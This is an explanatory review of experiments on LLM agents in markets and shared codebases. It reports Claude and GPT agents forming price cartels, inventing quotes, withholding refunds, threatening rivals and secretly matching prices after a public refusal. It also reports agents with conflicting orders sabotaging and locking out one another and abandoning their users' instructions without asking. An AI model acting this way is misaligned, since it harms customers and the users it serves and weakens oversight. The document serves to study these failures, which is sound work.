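If agents kept prices high only because they all ran on the same model, mixing models should restore competition. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, with four sellers in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model, all with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Each mix of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the sellers could not communicate. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.33 and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05.

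The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds. The sellers' gain is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The buyers' score measures their benefit from the market and is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price.

| Sellers | Price | Sellers' gain | Buyers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
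| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower the sellers' gain. The gain averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini and Claude earned more together than either did in single-model markets. Only the mix with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, and after correction for multiple comparisons, this result held under only one of Lee's two tests.

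Sellers that followed a high price earned more than the seller that set it. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average and earned more. If firms switched to whichever model earned more than its direct rivals, DeepSeek would probably spread. A market of only DeepSeek sellers had fairly low prices, so this kind of selection could help buyers.

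### Strategy, similarity or business language

The prices in Lee's data were high from the first round, before the sellers had any history to respond to. In that round, Gemini sellers charged 3.00 and Claude sellers charged 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. The prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5, so 2.50 is the middle of that range, and 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the maximum. The models may simply have picked a midpoint. Changing the cost or the maximum price would test this, but Lee kept both fixed.

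In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price then stayed at 3.00, which was bad for the sellers too. By Lee's demand formula, each earned about 0.03 a round, and a seller that dropped to 2.05 alone would have earned about 0.46. The agents didn't know the formula, but they could have discovered the gain by trying a lower price once. Instead of trying one, they described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

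The sellers also did little to punish undercutting, although in theory the threat of punishment sustains high prices. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. The GPT-4 agents in the earlier experiment behaved more as the theory predicts, responding to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds.

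Similarity between agents built on one model can explain why they start at the same price, but not why Gemini and Claude together kept prices so high. Language learned from business writing, which often warns about price wars, probably also helps keep prices high. The experiment with inserted plans shows that such language can affect prices even if the agent has not calculated anything.

Unequal costs don't necessarily restore competition. In a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which Lee summarises, two firms could each sell two products, and each had lower costs for one of them. Without communicating, GPT agents stopped selling the product that their rival could make more cheaply. This division lowers production costs but leaves each product with a single seller. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) extended this experiment to GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and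 found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

None of these studies reports changing a seller's costs partway through or adding a new seller after prices had settled. A new seller would be a hard test for a price agreement because it hasn't agreed to anything. Going from three sellers to four also raises the chance of another round needed to sustain the agreement from 67% to 75%. If the existing sellers retaliated as rarely as Gemini and Claude did, a new seller could undercut them slightly and take many of their customers.

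### Vending-Bench Arena

Agents have more ways to treat one another badly in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, manages stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. The second version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The headline score is an average of five runs, according to the research group Epoch AI.

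In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were. Each agent is scored only on its own money, so cheating a customer lowers its score only if it reduces later sales. The prompt also instructs models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance. Misconduct in the Arena is therefore stronger evidence of what a model will do under that instruction than of what it would do for an ordinary business.

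Models from more than one developer have organised cartels there. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a site for Claude users. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 also steered rivals to expensive suppliers and charged them high markups when they were desperate for stock. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a floor of $2.15 on drinks that cost every seller $1.50, according to Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of profit per bottle for a chance to take its rivals' customers, as in the game with three sellers.

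Claude Opus 5, which competed in the same round, broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two by GPT and one by Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 over six Arena runs. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed similar arrangements. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

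These cases look more strategic than the frozen prices in Lee's markets. The agents proposed agreements, and some then broke them when that paid more. But agents can succeed in the Arena without deception. According to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 there without it.

### What happened when Anthropic changed the training

According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training in business skills and training to resist adversarial agents. It left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, and Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared.

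Andon Labs, which developed the benchmark, describes a smaller change in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The company found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour of earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less often.

The new model also made less money in the version without rivals:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
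| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

A model running the only machine has nobody to collude with, so lost cartel profits can't explain this drop. Opus 4.8 may have bargained less well with suppliers, but the two models may also differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of the training, Anthropic would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. In an Arena with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. Anthropic's business training can't be the only source of such behaviour, since GPT-4 agents kept prices high in 2023 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor in 2026.

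### Who benefits from the cooperation

Fable 5 once refused an invitation to join a cartel, writing, "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices," according to NeuronFeed. But in its private reasoning, it concluded that matching its rivals' higher prices would probably maximise every seller's profit. An antitrust violation generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, so a seller that matches its rivals' prices without one may be acting legally, even though customers pay the same price as they would under an agreement.

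Telling agents not to collude may therefore achieve little. In *Institutional AI*, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. In a social dilemma such as a fishery, an institution usually has to help the group keep an agreement, whereas in a market it has to stop sellers from making or keeping one.

A score that counts only the players' payoffs doesn't show whether their cooperation harms customers. In *CoopEval*'s traveller's dilemma, contracts helped two sellers keep their prices high. The benchmark counts this as successful cooperation, but real shops that signed the same contract would form a cartel. Conversely, Opus 5's broken truces count as defection, although breaking a price agreement usually lowers prices for customers.

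Profits alone can mislead even as a measure of collusion. In the all-GPT markets, most sellers drifted to prices so high that many customers stopped buying, and buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. Yet the sellers' gain was −0.15, which looks like fierce competition. Higher prices also do harm that no seller gains from. In Lee's market, under 2% of potential demand goes unserved at the competitive price, compared with almost 24% at the monopoly price. Experiments with competing sellers therefore need to report buyers' gains and losses separately from sellers' profits.

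## Agents sharing a codebase, with common and with conflicting goals

The August 2026 study in which Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors also put Claude agents to work on shared software. Unlike rival sellers, who have a reason to undercut one another, the agents in most of these experiments had a common goal. In one experiment, their goals conflicted.

### Searching for flaws

Anthropic used the same prompt to ask 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could post on a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings before a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in a section of code the researchers assigned. The table shows how many flaws each group found. Some of the Opus figures come from *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the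 forum LessWrong.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating group | 266 | 41 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 14 |
| Flaws that both found | 12 | 3 |

With Mythos Preview, the group used 27 million tokens and found about 9.9 flaws per million, while the independent agents used 6.5 million and found about 3.2 per million. But the independent agents had to search the core directories, and roughly half of the group's flaws were outside them. Counting only the flaws inside those directories, the group found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on that basis. This slightly understates the group's efficiency, because the 27 million tokens include those it spent searching elsewhere.

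Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary because they found few of the same flaws. That is true of Opus 4.8, but with Mythos Preview the group found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, so the independent search added only nine.

The experiment can't isolate the forum's effect, because the group's agents also chose where to search and the independent agents did not. A better control would be agents that choose where to search but have no forum. Anthropic reports that agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects this kind of coordination to prevail in future. Anderson argues that independent agents can find a flaw confined to one piece of code, so coordination should matter more when a task requires combining findings.

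### Building a game

Writing a program together is harder for agents than searching for flaws, because each agent's code has to work with everyone else's, whereas an agent that misses a flaw doesn't hinder the others. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. To change the main version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that the group could merge or leave unmerged.

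With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups merged most of theirs, but they avoided conflict because each agent kept mostly to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their work while also sharing files.

Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. For each file an agent worked on, the score takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages over the files, with more weight on those where the agent itself wrote a larger proportion. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is

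(0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 18%.

An agent that wrote half of each file would score 50%. Small edits to other agents' files therefore make an agent look only slightly more collaborative.

A low score isn't necessarily bad, since human programmers also divide projects into separately owned parts to stay out of one another's way. Sharing code also didn't visibly improve the product. Every group's game, including Sonnet 5's, was bad, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve.

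Neither telling the agents which kinds of team to form nor appointing one of them CEO made much difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the study, argues that the CEO lacked real control, such as the power to cancel work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) suggests that a leader can help without such power. In its experiments, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Adding a lead to teams of Claude agents raised the value of the completed work at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. But those leads had a measurable goal, and it is hard to define one for a game that is supposed to be fun.

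Agents did far better on a large project in which a program could check every step. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, who used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. In early attempts at a previous version of the proof, agents had lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform that listed which statements still needed a proof solved that problem, but the 1,000 agents succeeded without that platform.

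A newer model is only one possible reason this project succeeded and the games failed. The researchers had already divided the proof into 60 statements and supplied 47 smaller results with their proofs, but they gave the game builders no such plan.

### Separate requests that can both succeed

In a large company, agents in one repository will often work for different people who haven't spoken to each other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest case, with two agents and two requests, in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. For example, one user wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option of descending order. A single line of code can do both, but if each agent rewrites that line for its own user, the two versions conflict.

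The table shows how often the final code satisfied both users when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. In the first column, the two users' requests required conflicting changes to the same code. In the second, the agents wrote separate pieces that had to exchange data, so they needed to agree on names and formats.

| | Same code | Separate pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
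| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Lack of skill explains little of the drop. In 58% of the cases where two agents worked on the same code at once and failed, each agent's changes passed its own tests, but no way of combining them passed both sets. In another condition, where agents could run the tests in advance, one agent with both requests succeeded 98% of the time, while two agents unaware of each other succeeded 38% of the time.

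Messages helped little because the agents often read them too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Success rose much more when each agent also received the other's request. But the prompt in that condition told both agents to solve both problems, so each was nearly doing the whole job itself. *CooperBench* (2026), another test of paired coding agents, similarly reports that many agents began to coordinate only after they had started writing code. When the prompt explained that someone would merge their separate versions, most coordinated while planning.

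In one setting that Paliskara and colleagues tested, four users each wanted a fix merged before a release, but there wasn't time for all four. Teams of Opus 5 agents, one per user, achieved 81% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 92% for a single agent serving everyone. The teams rarely merged the most valuable fixes first. When the researchers told the agents the release manager's priorities and had a lead drop the last fix, the teams reached 97%. An agent that pushes its own user's fix is doing its job, so the teams may have scored low more because they lacked an agreed ranking than because they were unwilling to cooperate.

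### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When 30 agents started on the game at the same moment, 18 created a branch, a separate working version of the code, with the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

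This matters most when the shared choice is bad. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of overloading a system. The chance that at least five of them do so is about 0.2% if they decide independently, but 10% if they always make the same choice. The average number of bad decisions is the same in both cases, so testing one agent at a time would not reveal the difference.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their total score. Similarity can also support cooperation. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, models cooperated more when they believed that their partner made decisions the same way they did. Similar agents are more likely to choose the same move, but that move can be either cooperation or defection. Anthropic doesn't say how long the game lasted or whether the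 agents knew its length. If they knew which round was the last, defecting together near the end could be a strategic choice by each agent.

In another experiment, agents that could not communicate managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

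More varied agents might not have avoided this failure, which Anthropic attributes to conformity. If asking more often wins a slot from another agent, every self-interested agent gains by doing so, whatever model it runs on. That would make the queue a social dilemma, like the fishery. The blog post recommends a fixed limit on each agent's requests, which would remove the incentive whether or not the agents are similar. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that this depends on their motives and willingness to collaborate.

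Agents can also hold back. When Sonnet 5 agents shared a computing budget, the proportion that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Each may have been waiting for another to take charge, as people in groups sometimes do, although the jobs also differed between team sizes.

Agents that share a single task can have the same problem even if they aren't similar. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes a project in which 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks. Early on, each agent could work on a different failing test. According to Anthropic, the agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because it was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

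### Facts spread across a group

The members of a group can together know enough to make the right decision without any of them realizing it. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates, and all four have read the same praise for the first. One of them also knows something that rules that candidate out. The group should choose the second candidate, but will do so only if that person speaks up and the others give the new fact enough weight.

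Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model with groups of four agents, who discussed the options and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Four agents voting at random would give the correct option a majority 5/16, or 31%, of the time, so for most models the discussion helped little or not at all. Human groups in experiments also tend to base their decisions on what every member already knows.

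A related experiment tested the opposite mistake, trusting a source too much. An agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting would improve their results when facts are hidden but worsen them when a source lies, and that making them more sceptical would do the reverse. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can get better at judging when to trust.

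A team of agents can fail even when the right agent has the relevant facts. Paliskara and colleagues had agents for individual patients book urgent appointments at a full clinic. In some scenarios, a patient's information arrived in a single call, and in others it was scattered over several. Scattering the information widened the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol teams and a single coordinating agent from 4 percentage points to almost 36. It had little effect on Opus 5 teams, which trailed by 12 points with the facts together and by 14 with them scattered. In 80% of the scattered cases where an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

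### Three agents with incompatible orders

The requests in the study by Mediratta and colleagues always had a joint solution. Anthropic ran an experiment in which they had none. It instructed three copies of a model to convert the same Python program, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. The copies did not know about one another at first, and each had full control of the machine that ran the program. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

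With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled the conflict in one of the three ways within two hours.

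With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but in some of these one agent had first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. According to the LessWrong summary, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, ahead of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. As with free-riding, more capable agents were not reliably more cooperative, and Anthropic notes that greater capability can let agents take forceful action sooner.

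In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in. This was probably the best they could do, since none of them could know which user had the final say.

Some Mythos 5 groups settled the conflict themselves by holding a contest to see which language's version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their conversions. In one episode, the Rust agent proposed a contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that favoured Rust. The agent compared its chances under different ways of settling the conflict and picked one that the others might accept, which habit alone doesn't explain well.

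According to the blog post, such a truce fails two of the three users, whose agents abandoned their instructions without asking. If we measured only cooperation between agents, the truce would count as a success, as would the price agreements. Agents may even cooperate when their operators want them to work separately, as OpenAI agents did during a 2026 attack on another company's systems.

It is unknown how often agents would fight like this in ordinary use. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe a specific case. The blog post notes that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents unusually broad powers, and that Anthropic tested only its own models and released no code. The results show how such a conflict can develop once it exists, at least among copies of Claude.

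### Knowing the norms without following them

Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but that they lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". The models learned about human norms from text, without the long history of dealings through which people came to follow those norms. Agents and people also differ in how much effort communication takes relative to the work itself. People hold meetings because a misunderstanding can waste weeks of work, whereas an agent can often do a task with about as little effort as it takes to explain it.

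Prompting also made a difference in the clinic experiment. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single coordinating agent. The teams were able to do the job, but they needed explicit instructions. In a new situation, nobody may know in advance which instruction is missing.

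Anthropic's other explanation is that agents lack the institutions that keep people honest. An agent has no reputation to protect, can't take a dispute to court, and works with agents that won't remember how it behaved. Courts and peer review change what people gain by misleading others, even though they don't make any individual a better judge of the truth. Tewolde and colleagues' results partly fit this argument, since contracts and mediators made the same models far more cooperative. Reputation helped much less, so giving agents a record of one another's behaviour may not be enough.

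A record of edits can even make agents overwrite each other more often. When Mediratta and colleagues had two agents take turns on the same code, letting them see the edit history raised the share of handovers in which one overwrote the other's work from 15% to 30%. The history showed who had changed what, but not that the other agent was working for someone else, and the agents often compared the earlier edits with their own request and treated them as failed attempts to carry it out. Without the history, they sometimes took the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

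Anthropic ran no human teams on any of these tasks, so its results can't show whether people would do better. Research on hidden profiles suggests that people would make some of the same mistakes, but it gives no success rate for these decisions. Human programmers with contradictory orders could usually ask a manager, and most could lose their jobs for sabotaging a colleague. A fair comparison would therefore need two sets of human teams, one that could ask a manager and one that had only the shared machine and the deadline that the agents had.
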